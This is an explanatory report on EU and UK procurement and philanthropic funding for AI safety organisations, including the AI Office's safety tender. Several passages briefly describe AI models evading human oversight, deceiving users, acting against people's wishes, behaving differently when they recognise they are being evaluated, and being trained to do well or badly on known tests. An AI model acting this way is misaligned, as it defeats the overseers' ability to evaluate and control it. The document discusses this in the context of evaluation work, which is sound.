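# Government contracts as income for European AI safety organisations

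## What does it mean for an AI safety organisation to earn money from government?

An AI safety organisation is a non-profit, or a company with a social mission, whose main purpose is to reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its staff may study how an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, test whether models deceive their users, or advise legislators. Philanthropists have paid for most of this work. In Europe (here the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway), some of these organisations now also sell governments tests of AI models, estimates of how the models might cause harm, and policy analysis. Their customers are national ministries, AI security institutes (government bodies that study and test advanced models), and the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as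 those behind ChatGPT.

Money from such sales is earned revenue because the payer gets a service in return. But governments also give money away, and a single line for "government funding" in an annual report may cover gifts, sales or both.

### Four kinds of public money

Under the Financial Regulation, which governs the EU budget, a grant is "a financial contribution by way of donation", while under a public contract an institution pays a price for goods, works or services. National rules differ in detail but also separate donations from purchases.

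With a service contract, the buyer decides what it needs and describes it in a tender, a public invitation to bid. *Service Contract* (2025), which the European External Action Service (the EU's diplomatic service) wrote to buy advice on medical insurance, shows the usual EU terms, though other buyers can adjust them. The EU owns the worldwide rights to everything the contractor produces for it. The contractor keeps ownership of material it already had, but licenses it to the EU for free. The price is fixed, so the contractor keeps any money left over and pays for any overrun.

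A subcontractor does part of the work, and the contract holder pays it. The government defines the task and the contract holder divides it up. Under the External Action Service's terms, the contract holder needs written permission to use any subcontractor it did not name in its bid, and it alone is responsible to the buyer for the work. The EU also owns the subcontractor's results. The subcontractor keeps any surplus from the price it agreed with the contract holder.

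A project grant (an "action grant" in EU law) starts from the recipient's own proposal, although the funder sets the objectives of the call. Under the European Commission's model grant agreement, the funder does not own the results but gets a free licence to use the recipient's documents for policy and publicity. The accounting is tighter, however. A grant cannot exceed the project's eligible costs, and someone other than the funder must normally pay part of them. Flat-rate funding for overheads such as rent and management is capped at 7 per cent of direct costs unless the Commission authorises more.

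EU grants are also not allowed to produce a profit, and if one does, the Commission can recover its share. Projects run by non-profits are exempt, but the cap on eligible costs still applies, so the exemption mainly protects income that the project earns, such as course fees. With a lump-sum grant, the Commission pays an agreed amount once the recipient has done the work, without checking what it actually cost, which makes the grant close to a fixed price.

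Lastly, an operating grant helps pay the running costs of an organisation whose aims support an EU policy. The organisation draws up a work programme and the EU contributes to it. An organisation may receive only one operating grant a year from the EU budget, and money it puts into reserves does not count as profit. Of the four, this is the closest to unrestricted funding, which an organisation can spend on anything within its mission.

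| Kind of money | Who sets the task | Who owns the result | What happens to a surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | The government buyer | The buyer | The contractor keeps it |
| Subcontract | The buyer, then the contract holder | The buyer | The subcontractor keeps it |
| Project grant | The recipient, within the funder's call | The recipient | The grant normally shrinks to match costs; non-profits may keep project income |
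| Operating grant | The recipient, in support of a public policy | The recipient | No profit allowed, but reserves do not count |

Suppose first that a small institute receives a €200,000 grant from the Commission. The institute wants to find out how well AI models can hide their abilities from testers. It budgets €250,000 of eligible costs and persuades the Commission to cover 80 per cent (the rate varies by programme), so it has to find the other €50,000. At the 7 per cent rate, only about €16,400 of the budget is for overheads. If rent, accounting and management actually cost €40,000, the institute is short of nearly €24,000 more. It then has to raise about €74,000 in total elsewhere, quite possibly from a philanthropist. It owns its findings and can publish them. If eligible costs come to only €230,000, the grant falls to €184,000.

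In the second case, the Commission buys a set of tests for €200,000. The institute spends €180,000 on staff, computing and all overheads to do the work the Commission chose. Only the remaining €20,000 is free for it to spend on studying hidden abilities or anything else. If the work had cost €230,000, the institute would have lost €30,000. Under the External Action Service's terms, it would get no advance, so it would have to pay salaries itself until the buyer had approved the work. Its liability for damage could reach three times the contract's value, or €600,000, with no ceiling for gross negligence. The EU would own the tests.

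### Why governments buy this work

The European Commission has to regulate some of the most technically difficult products on the market. *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), its notice for a €9 million tender, gives its enforcement tasks under the AI Act as the reason for seeking outside contractors. According to the notice, Articles 89 and 92 allow the AI Office to monitor whether providers of general-purpose models comply and to evaluate the models themselves. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply, reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

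Article 92 creates most of the technical work. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. These powers are new, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* gives their date of application as 2 August 2026.

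Two weeks before that date, the Commission adopted detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may ask for a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would track the tests. It can find its experts through an open call, the Act's scientific panel or an ordinary procurement procedure. An organisation that wins a contract may therefore end up gathering evidence in an enforcement case, which is a different role from commenting on enforcement as a think tank.

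Many of these purchases are for model evaluations or risk models. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The testers may give it a set of problems, try to make it misbehave ("red-teaming"), or compare how far people get at a dangerous task with and without its help (an "uplift study"). A risk model describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. For example, a criminal group that wants to extort money from a hospital has to find a flaw in the hospital's network, write software that exploits it, and spread through the system before anyone notices. A risk model sets out those steps and estimates how likely each is to succeed, how much damage would follow, and how an AI model's help would change those figures. From this the analysts derive a threshold, a level of ability above which the danger calls for action. An evaluation then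 measures whether a particular model has crossed it. Test scores are hard to interpret without a risk model, and analysts need evaluations to know whether the scenario applies to any existing model.

Few officials could do this work when the Act came into force. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a brief comparing the AI Office with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that in March 2025 the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. The office was still being set up at that point, seventeen months before its power to evaluate took effect. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped to draft the Act, was no more hopeful about national regulators. In remarks that the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Newsletter #77* relayed in spring 2025, he described most member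 states as "almost broke" and losing their experts to technology companies that pay more. His judgement came without figures, but a salary gap would explain why a government that cannot recruit specialists might hire an organisation that employs them for a year.

Governments can build this expertise themselves, and UK AISI had evaluated 16 models by the time Thurnherr and colleagues wrote. British public buyers still use outside suppliers, however. A notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, records a contract of 2 October 2025 with SaferAI, an AI safety organisation in Paris. It was a direct award, meaning that the buyer chose the supplier without open competition. The stated reason was that only SaferAI could provide the service, on technical grounds. The buyer received one bid but had not published a call for others. The notice therefore suggests that the buyer thought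 the expertise was scarce, but it is weaker evidence that no other supplier had it.

### Philanthropy as the starting point

For most AI safety organisations, a government contract adds to a budget funded by donors, and the field has few donors. The fullest current count is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grant-making platform that is itself one of the funders listed. The bulletin's figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million. Coefficient Giving, the American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of that, or 72 per cent. The next three are Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with $60 million; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $35 million; and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, with $30 million. Together, these four funders account for 94 per cent of the total.

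The total is rough because many entries are estimates and some money may be counted twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for general global catastrophic risks. If we counted only the $324 million from its dedicated AI fund, its share would still be 67 per cent.

Some funders on the list share the same donors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient's money. In 2026 Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round, and Jaan Tallinn provided the rest. Moskovitz and Tallinn are also backing a new joint fund, Lightcone Commons. An organisation with grants from all three funders could report three sources of income and still depend heavily on two people.

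The field is growing fast, and its funding appears to be becoming less concentrated. Manifund's expected figures for 2026 total roughly $1.85 billion. Coefficient's $1 billion would be 54 per cent of that, though it also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. The largest new funder, at an estimated $250 million, is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. By 1 November 2026 it had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that includes model safety. Money from the foundation would widen the donor base of an organisation that wants to test OpenAI's models for a regulator, but it could also create a conflict of interest.

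Europe has its own funders. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, some of it for causes other than AI. The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors. In an August job advertisement, it put its target for the year at about $100 million. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years through the Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin.

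It is unclear how much of this money reaches European organisations. Manifund counts it by funder, not by the recipient's country, and has no 2025 totals for Astralis or the Berlin foundation. The grantees named by the Berlin foundation include Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and the KIRA Center, a German think tank. Astralis lists the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. These lists don't give amounts, so they don't show how far any of these organisations depends on one donor.

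The American research organisation FAR.AI announced its funding commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The announcement lists five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Three of the five are in Manifund's table, so even a deliberately broad appeal raised money from much the same donors.

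Philanthropy can be generous in ways that public buyers rarely are. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, $25.6 million in general support over three years. But philanthropic funding can also stop. The Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and a successor replaced it. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund, the plan seems not to have gone ahead.

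A government customer might cushion an organisation against losses like these, since a ministry's budget does not depend on the same few fortunes. The sums are still small compared with philanthropy. The AI Office's €9 million tender is worth roughly a fortieth of what Coefficient gave in 2025, although even part of it could matter a great deal to an organisation with a dozen staff. But ministries also have priorities, and elections change them. Astralis refuses money from governments as well as from major AI companies. Taking government contracts may spread an organisation's risk across more payers, or it may replace dependence on a donor's judgement with dependence on a government's.

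## How does a European Commission tender work, and can a small non-profit win one?

A small non-profit is eligible to bid for and win a European Commission contract, as are companies, universities and individuals. But before the Commission scores a bid, it checks whether the bidder has enough money, experience and qualified staff. A young organisation funded by donations can fail this check however good its proposal is, so such organisations usually bid jointly with a larger one.

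The Commission buys under the Financial Regulation, whose current version (Regulation 2024/2509) dates from September 2024. National ministries follow their own countries' procurement laws, which implement EU directives. AKD's *White paper on EU Financial Regulation* (2025), a law firm's guide for bidders, warns that the two sets of rules differ in a few important ways.

### Small contracts and full tenders

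The expected value of a contract determines how much competition the Commission has to organise. The value bands below come from Annex I of the regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2022)223* (2024).

| Expected value | Minimum competition |
|---|---|
| Up to €15,000 | The Commission may negotiate with one supplier |
| Over €15,000, up to €60,000 | At least three candidates |
| Over €60,000, below €140,000 | At least five candidates |
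| €140,000 or more | A notice in the EU's Official Journal and, normally, a full tender |

The European Commission revises the top threshold every two years, and lowered it from €143,000 to €140,000 for 2026 and 2027. Building works and contracts for EU delegations abroad have different thresholds.

Some procedures are simple enough that a lone researcher could meet their conditions. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) looked for experts on AI and fundamental rights in its *Negotiated procedure for a low value contract* (2025). Candidates had two weeks to register by email and did not have to send documents at that stage. One person could fill both of the roles the agency described and prove each kind of experience with a single publication or project.

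The Commission can also award a larger contract directly on technical grounds, as the British buyer did with SaferAI. Under Annex I, it can do this only if there is no reasonable alternative and it did not create the monopoly itself by describing its needs too narrowly.

### From notice to bid

A full tender opens with a notice on Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), the online supplement to the Official Journal. The Commission may announce its plans up to a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported in spring 2025 that the AI Office would soon invite bids for its safety tender, which gave small organisations time to look for partners.

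Bidders have little time once the notice is published. They normally get at least 37 days, or 32 if they can submit electronically. The notice for *New methodologies to assess inequality* (2026), a research tender from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, appeared on 6 May. Bidders could ask questions until 28 May and had to submit by 8 June. For the AI safety tender, the Commission allowed more than six weeks, from 10 July to 25 August 2025, but this was in the middle of the European summer holidays.

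The notice links to the specifications, a much longer document that describes the work, the conditions for bidders and the scoring method. The European Commission's *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots*, for example, specifies two chatbots to explain the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The buyer is DG CNECT, the Commission department that also ran the AI safety tender.

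Bidders can ask questions in writing, and the Commission sends its answers to all of them. It does not have to answer questions that arrive less than six working days before the deadline. With few exceptions, bidders may not contact the Commission about the tender in any other way, even if they regularly talk to the AI Office. Organisations may advise the Commission while it is still planning a tender, but the Commission must then make sure this does not distort the competition.

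The bid consists of a technical proposal, a price and a set of signed declarations. The bidder needs a nine-digit code from the EU's Participant Register and may write the bid in any official EU language. It is bound by its offer for a fixed period, which is six months in the inequality tender.

### The checks that small bidders fail

The Commission first has to rule out bidders in an "exclusion situation", such as bankruptcy, unpaid taxes or fraud. When bidding, an organisation only needs to sign a declaration that it is not in such a situation, and usually only the likely winner has to provide evidence. An honest and solvent non-profit should have little trouble meeting this requirement.

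The selection criteria are harder to meet. They concern the bidder rather than the proposal. A bidder that misses one minimum is rejected, and extra experience earns no points at this stage. Small organisations tend to struggle with three of these criteria.

The Commission may require bidders to have a minimum yearly turnover of up to twice the contract's estimated annual value, or more if it can justify that. One lot (a part that bidders can win separately) of the inequality tender is worth €200,000 over 18 months, or about €133,000 a year, so the limit would be about €267,000. For a €1.8 million contract over three years, it would be €1.2 million. The chatbot tender required an average yearly turnover of only €100,000 over two years. However, turnover usually means sales, and a charity may have a large income but hardly any sales. Under Annex I, a bidder with a valid reason may prove its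 financial capacity with other documents if the Commission considers them appropriate.

The requirement for past contracts is probably a bigger obstacle. The European Commission wanted bidders for its chatbot contract to have completed at least two similar projects in the previous three years, each worth at least €50,000, and to list the amounts they had invoiced. An AI safety organisation may have published well-known evaluations without invoicing anyone for them. Annex I lets buyers count work older than three years where that helps competition, but this doesn't help an organisation founded two years ago.

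The Commission also looks at CVs. The chatbot team needed a data protection lawyer with at least five years' experience and an engineer who had put AI systems into operation. Everyone due to work on the contract had to submit a CV and show their link to the bidder. A consultancy can pick suitable people from hundreds of employees, but a non-profit with ten staff may not have a lawyer.

Dividing a tender into lots makes this easier, because the Commission can set the minimum for each lot separately. Under the European Union's Financial Regulation, buyers must divide tenders this way whenever appropriate. The Joint Research Centre split its €1.1 million inequality tender into six lots, some worth only €140,000. It still had to run a full tender, because the procedure depends on the total value of the lots.

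### Bidding with others

A small organisation that cannot meet the criteria alone can still do so by joining a consortium, working as a subcontractor, or bidding in its own name and relying on another firm's capacity.

The members of a consortium bid together and usually combine their turnover, projects and staff for the selection checks. They appoint a leader, who signs the contract for all of them. Each member accepts joint and several liability, so it is responsible to the Commission for the whole contract, not just its own share.

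Suppose a consultancy, a university and a small non-profit win a €1.5 million contract, and the non-profit's share is €150,000. If the consultancy goes bankrupt halfway through, the Commission can hold the non-profit responsible for the missing work. Under terms like the External Action Service's, which cap liability at three times the contract's value, the non-profit could owe up to €4.5 million in damages, thirty times its share. The members can agree among themselves that whoever causes a loss will pay for it, but the non-profit may recover very little from a bankrupt partner.

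The Commission rejects a consortium's bid if the membership changes between the submission deadline and the signing of the contract. The exceptions are when another company has taken over a member, or when the group can do without a member that turns out to be ineligible. An organisation cannot join two consortia in the same tender.

A subcontractor has no such joint liability, and it can appear in several competing bids, as long as the bidders prepare them independently. A specialist that expects three consultancies to bid could offer its services to all three. Under the chatbot rules, a bidder must name any subcontractor that will do more than 15 per cent of the work or whose capacity the bidder needs to pass the selection checks, and that subcontractor must sign a letter of commitment. This gives a specialist some bargaining power, since a bidder that needs its track record cannot easily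 drop it. The Commission must approve any change to the named subcontractors before signature. It can also reserve critical tasks for the main bidder, although it did not do so as a general rule in the chatbot tender.

The non-profit can stay in charge while relying on another firm's capacity. If its turnover is too low, for example, it could rely on a larger firm's. The Commission may then ask that firm to sign the contract too or to guarantee it, so few firms are likely to do this as a favour. If the non-profit relies on another firm's experience or qualifications, that firm must do the part of the work that requires them. The Commission disregards "abstract commitments" to make resources available.

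### How price and quality decide the winner

Bids that pass the checks get a quality score out of 100. The Commission combines it with the price, using weights that it has published in advance. The formula in the chatbot specifications is:

Total = (cheapest price ÷ this bid's price × 100 × price weight) + (quality score × quality weight)

The cheapest bid therefore gets full marks for price, and a bid that costs twice as much gets half. The table shows two imaginary bids under two example sets of weights.

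| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1.8 million | €1.5 million |
| Quality score | 85 | 75 |
| Price score | 83.3 | 100 |
| Total at 70% quality, 30% price | **84.5** | 82.5 |
| Total at 60% quality, 40% price | 84.3 | **85.0** |

Bid A wins if quality counts for more than 62.5 per cent of the score, and Bid B wins below that. With a 60/40 weighting, Bid A could still have won by cutting its price by about 2 per cent, to €1.76 million. An organisation that is confident of its expertise should check the weights before it sets its price.

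The Commission's inequality tender uses 70/30 weights, and its chatbot tender uses 60/40. The Commission's notice for the AI safety tender describes the lots and their tasks but gives no weights, so it does not show how price affected that competition.

In the chatbot tender, 50 of the 100 quality points were for the technical approach, 30 for the timetable, team and risk management, and 20 for maintenance and possible later uses. Excellent engineers with a careless project plan could therefore lose to a competent firm with a thorough one. They could also be eliminated, because a bid had to earn at least half the points under each heading.

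If a price looks abnormally low, the Commission has to ask the bidder to explain it, and can reject the bid if the explanation is unsatisfactory. A non-profit that covers part of its costs with donations should be ready to explain its price.

### From award to payment

The Commission informs all bidders of the result at the same time and tells the losers why they lost and how they can challenge the decision. Losing bidders whose bids were ranked can ask for the winner's name, its price and the strengths of its bid, and the Commission has 15 days to reply. This lets an organisation learn about its competitors from a failed bid.

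After the Commission picks a winner, the Financial Regulation requires it to wait before signing any contract above the €140,000 threshold, so that losing bidders can object. This standstill period is normally ten days when the Commission sends the results electronically. Disputes go to the EU's courts in Luxembourg. After signature, the Commission has 30 days to send an award notice for publication on TED.

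Some purchases never get an award notice of their own. Under a framework contract, the Commission agrees the general terms with one or more suppliers, usually for up to four years, and places specific orders later. It has until 30 June of the following year to list those orders on its website, and may group together all of one supplier's orders under the same framework. Contracts below the threshold also appear in a yearly list. Outsiders may therefore not learn about a small AI safety contract until more than a year after the Commission signed it.

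The Commission pays after the work is delivered. The chatbot contract runs for 18 months and ties payments to three reports, due in months 5, 12 and 18. The Commission has 30 days to approve or reject each report. If it rejects one, the contractor has 15 days to correct it, and the Commission then has another 30 days to decide. A single rejection can therefore delay approval until 75 days after delivery.

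A contractor that does well may get more work without a new competition, so an organisation that misses the first tender may also miss the follow-up. In the chatbot tender, the Commission reserved the right to buy similar services from the winner for three years, worth up to half the original contract's value.

### Bidders from outside the EU

Organisations from non-EU countries can bid if their country has a procurement agreement with the EU. The most important agreement is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which covers the Commission's larger tenders. The United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and the United States are parties to it. A London institute can therefore compete for a tender like the chatbot one on the same terms as a Paris institute, though American consultancies can also compete on those terms.

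Access rules can differ between buyers. The Fundamental Rights Agency is not part of the WTO agreement, so it closed its small AI contract to bidders who had no other agreement to rely on. Subcontractors have more freedom. In the chatbot tender, the access rules did not apply to them, provided nobody used subcontracting to get around the rules, but EU sanctions applied to everyone.

Companies from countries without an agreement, such as China, are in a weak position. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held in a Turkish company's case over a Croatian railway contract that companies from countries outside the WTO agreement cannot claim equal treatment under the EU's procurement directives (Agence Europe, *Court of Justice interprets EU rules on award of public contracts*, 2024). The Commission then issued guidance that, according to Deloitte Legal's *EU Commission guidance on EU procurement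 participation*, leaves public buyers wide discretion over whether and how to admit such companies.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation on public contracts and concessions* (September 2026) would replace the three procurement directives with one regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to its explanatory memorandum, public buyers could restrict participation, require a minimum share of European content or give European bids an advantage in the scoring. The Commission could close certain procedures to bidders from countries that have no agreement with the EU. It could also restrict a partner country's access if that country broke its promise to treat EU companies equally, or if essential EU interests were at stake.

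British and Swiss organisations would therefore keep their access by default, but it would be less secure. The proposal still needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered it in *EU's procurement act reportedly targets China* (Tao and Ma, 2026).

Other parts of the proposal would help small bidders more directly. They would limit excessive turnover requirements and unjustified demands for earlier public-sector work, and set a minimum weight for quality, with a higher minimum for labour-intensive contracts. Model evaluation and policy analysis might well count as labour-intensive.

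None of this would automatically change the AI Office's own tenders, because the new regulation applies to the buyers that the directives cover now, such as national ministries. The Commission can update Annex I of the Financial Regulation, which contains the turnover limits, to match changes in the directives. The rules on access for foreign bidders are in the main text of the Financial Regulation, so changing them would probably take separate legislation.

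### Do consultancies win by default?

In July 2025, SamuelK, an adviser on EU procurement, argued that AI safety organisations were missing out on this money because they didn't apply for it. In *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, posted on LessWrong with a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, SamuelK (2025) wrote that AI tenders worth millions routinely go to "the same standard consultants", and that these firms know little about AI safety but "win by default" because they understand the paperwork and the experts don't apply.

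SamuelK had a commercial interest in saying so, because they worked for Tendery, a company that helps organisations bid, and used the post to offer its services. The help was free for forum readers, but it could still bring Tendery new clients. The post includes no figures on who bids or wins. The €9.08 million in its title is the total value of all six lots of the AI Office's tender, the largest of which was worth €2 million.

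The rules partly support the claim. Under the chatbot formula, the cheapest bid gets full marks for price, so a lone bidder always does. It needs only half marks for quality, which means a mediocre consultancy can win if nobody better bids. This may happen fairly often. The European Commission's memorandum cites the European Court of Auditors, which found that competition for public contracts had declined over a decade and that single-bid procedures had become more common. Those findings cover public procurement in general, not AI contracts specifically.

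"By default" also misleadingly suggests that applying would be enough to win. A consultancy that has already invoiced similar projects, has a lawyer on staff and can wait to be paid has advantages over a non-profit, even if the non-profit writes a better application. Some organisations may not have applied because they read the criteria and saw that they would fail.

The post advises organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, and suggests that those with 15 to 50 might manage alone. These numbers are only a rule of thumb, as Annex I allows buyers to ask how many people a bidder employs but sets no minimum. A team of five with enough turnover and the right projects could have qualified for the chatbot tender. For many AI safety organisations, a lack of paid work to cite is likely to be a bigger problem than a lack of staff. A small contract or subcontract can help, since it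 gives them a client and an invoice to show in their next bid.

Individual awards can seem to support the claim without settling it. The Publications Office of the EU's *Provision of Consultancy on Implementation plan to establish coordinating regulator/Authority* records a €60,000 contract for advice on setting up an authority for the AI Act. The Dublin office of KPMG, one of the world's largest consultancies, won the contract in a competition where quality counted for 80 per cent. But planning a new public body is ordinary work for a consultancy, and AI safety expertise might not have improved the bid much. The AI Office's safety tender is a fairer test because it was for risk models and evaluations, which AI safety organisations specialise in.

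## What did the AI Office buy in its €9 million safety tender, and who won?

The AI Office bought risk models, tests and regular briefings on five kinds of danger from general-purpose AI, as well as software for running the tests. Both consultancies and AI safety organisations won some of this work. FAR.AI, an American non-profit, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and the American non-profits METR and Epoch AI also hold contracts. Two European consultancies, Capgemini and Technopolis Group, lead the work on cyberattacks and on sociotechnical risks. The only European AI safety organisations among the known winners are SaferAI, a member of FAR.AI's consortium, and GovAI, a British research organisation subcontracted by the consortium.

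### Dates and money

The Commission announced the tender (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032) in spring 2025, and MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) covered it on 2 May. The Commission accepted bids from 10 July to 25 August. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. That programme ends with the current EU budget in 2027, so a follow-up tender would probably need money from the next budget.

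The winners received their contracts late in 2025, according to *‘You should freak out’*, a March 2026 Irish Times article. Technopolis Group first met with the Commission about its project in January 2026 and will work on it until the end of 2028. FAR.AI announced a three-year project on 2 February. Contractors that started in January had about seven months to prepare before the AI Office's power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August.

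Sources give two values for the tender because they describe it at different stages. In spring, the Future of Life Institute reported €9,080,000. The European Commission estimated €9,330,000 in its notice of 10 July. SamuelK still used the lower figure in a forum post that month, and news reports rounded it to €9 million. The Commission probably raised its estimate for one or more lots by a total of €250,000 before it invited bids, so €9.33 million is the better figure to cite. The signed contracts may be worth less because bidders also competed on price.

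The six lots differ in size, and SamuelK put the largest at €2 million. The average is about €1.56 million, or roughly €520,000 a year for three years. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year including overheads, an average lot pays for three or four people.

### What the contractors have to do

Five of the lots each cover one kind of risk. Their contractors have similar tasks, although the European Commission notes that the scope varies by lot. The biological part of lot 1 is a good example because two of the winners have described it in some detail: FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026), and SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit (SecureBio, 2026).

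The contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to build a risk model. For example, they might work out where a person with some laboratory training usually fails when trying to make a dangerous virus, and which of those failures an AI model could prevent. The threshold could then be the point at which a model solves laboratory problems better than most virologists.

Next, the contractors need tests that show whether a model has reached the threshold. The Commission wants the contractors to fit existing public evaluations into the new framework. SecureBio will supply its Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge, and will write new tests for scenarios that existing ones don't cover.

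The new tests will be private to the Commission, which makes them harder to game. AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so a model may have seen the answers to a published test. A company could also train its model specifically to do well (or badly) on a test it knew about. But outside researchers cannot check a secret test for mistakes, and the organisation that wrote it cannot use it to build a public reputation, as it could with a test it had developed on a grant.

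SecureBio will also have human experts take the tests, a practice evaluators call human baselining. A model that answers 40 per cent of the questions correctly would be worrying if specialists averaged 25 per cent, but much less so if they averaged 90 per cent.

The contractors then write a standard procedure and a reporting template, so that different teams assess models in the same way. This appears to be what Technopolis calls a "technical compliance toolkit" and Capgemini calls technical compliance methodologies. Consistency matters because a company facing a fine may argue that the Commission treated its competitors differently.

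Two tasks continue throughout the contract. The contractors regularly brief the Commission on new models, incidents, safeguards and elicitation techniques (ways to get a model to show its full abilities). The AI Office can also order complex evaluations when it needs them, including red-teaming and uplift studies. For an uplift study, the contractor has to recruit participants and design a safe substitute for the dangerous task. A large firm can move staff onto such a study at short notice more easily than a non-profit with ten employees.

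### The winners, lot by lot

In lot 1 (CBRN), FAR.AI leads a consortium with SecureBio and SaferAI. The consortium has three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats, and EquiStamp for evaluation engineering. SecureBio's announcement calls the subcontractors consortium members too, but FAR.AI's description of the legal roles is more likely to be right because it leads the consortium. The difference matters because subcontractors do not share the members' joint liability.

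The group looks strongest in biology. SecureBio's four areas of work are all biological, and FAR.AI credits only one participant, Nemesys Insights, with expertise in chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

Lot 2 covers cyber offence, the use of AI to attack computer systems. Capgemini leads the consortium, with Wavestone, another French consultancy, and LNE, France's national laboratory for measurement and testing (Capgemini, 2026). Capgemini names no AI safety organisation among the partners. The consortium will study risks such as models that automatically find software flaws, write programs to exploit them, or coordinate large-scale attacks. Capgemini says the partners contribute expertise in cyber risk management, operational security, AI evaluation and conformity assessment (checking products against legal or technical requirements).

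Lot 3 covers loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. The Irish Times found in procurement records that Epoch AI, which tracks developments in AI, has a contract for this work. The newspaper also reported contracts with EquiStamp and with METR, which has worked with several leading AI companies. METR is to help officials spot signs of models evading human oversight, which fits lot 3, but it might be working on lot 6, since it specialises in testing what AI systems can do on their own. EquiStamp's contract may be its subcontract in lot 1. The newspaper did not say who leads lot 3.

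Thresholds for loss of control will be especially hard to agree on. The second International AI Safety Report, a review guided by 100 experts, says researchers disagree about whether outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible (quoted in the Irish Times). With a biological threat, the contractors can at least study how people have made weapons before. Tests for loss of control are also less reliable, because AI models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated.

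Lot 4 covers harmful manipulation, such as using AI to deceive people or change their behaviour against their interests. FAR.AI will do red-teaming as a subcontractor. FAR.AI did not name the lead contractor in its announcement, so the consortium could be anything from a group of specialists to a consultancy that hired FAR.AI for the technical work.

Lot 5 covers sociotechnical risks, a broad term for harms that depend on how people and institutions use AI, such as discrimination. Technopolis, a policy consultancy, is working on it with TNO, a Dutch public research organisation; Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that works on the responsible use of algorithms; WIK-Consult, a German consultancy; and Spark, which Technopolis does not describe. Academics from Leiden and Oxford are also taking part. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary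 guide to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Lot 6 is for an "agentic evaluation interface", which covers software, help with cloud computing, and a method for running many kinds of tests. It focuses on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by running programs and visiting websites. A multiple-choice test needs only questions and an answer key, but to test an agent, evaluators have to give it a simulated computer, record what it does, and check the result. The other contractors will presumably run some of their tests on this interface, so its design could limit what they can measure.

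The tender notice describes lot 6 as a platform on which the AI Office could run studies of the risks of AI agents. On its AI Act help site, the European Commission describes the lot as dedicated to evaluating the safety and security of agents, which sounds more like a study than a platform. The same help page calls the Commission's thinking on how to regulate agents preliminary, so the AI Office was buying the platform before it had decided whether agents needed a separate strategy.

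| Lot | Organisation | Role | Type | European? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | FAR.AI | Leader | AI safety organisation | No |
| | SecureBio | Member | Biosecurity non-profit | No |
| | SaferAI | Member | AI safety organisation | Yes |
| | GovAI | Subcontractor | AI safety organisation | Yes |
| | Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | Consultancy | No |
| | EquiStamp | Subcontractor | AI testing company | No |
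| 2. Cyber offence | Capgemini | Leader | Consultancy | Yes |
| | Wavestone | Member | Consultancy | Yes |
| | LNE | Member | Public laboratory | Yes |
| 3. Loss of control | Epoch AI | Unclear | AI research non-profit | No |
| | METR (probably this lot) | Unclear | AI safety organisation | No |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI | Subcontractor | AI safety organisation | No |
| | Leader unclear | | | |
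| 5. Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group | Leader | Consultancy | Yes |
| | TNO | Partner | Public research organisation | Yes |
| | Algorithm Audit | Partner | Non-profit for responsible algorithms | Yes |
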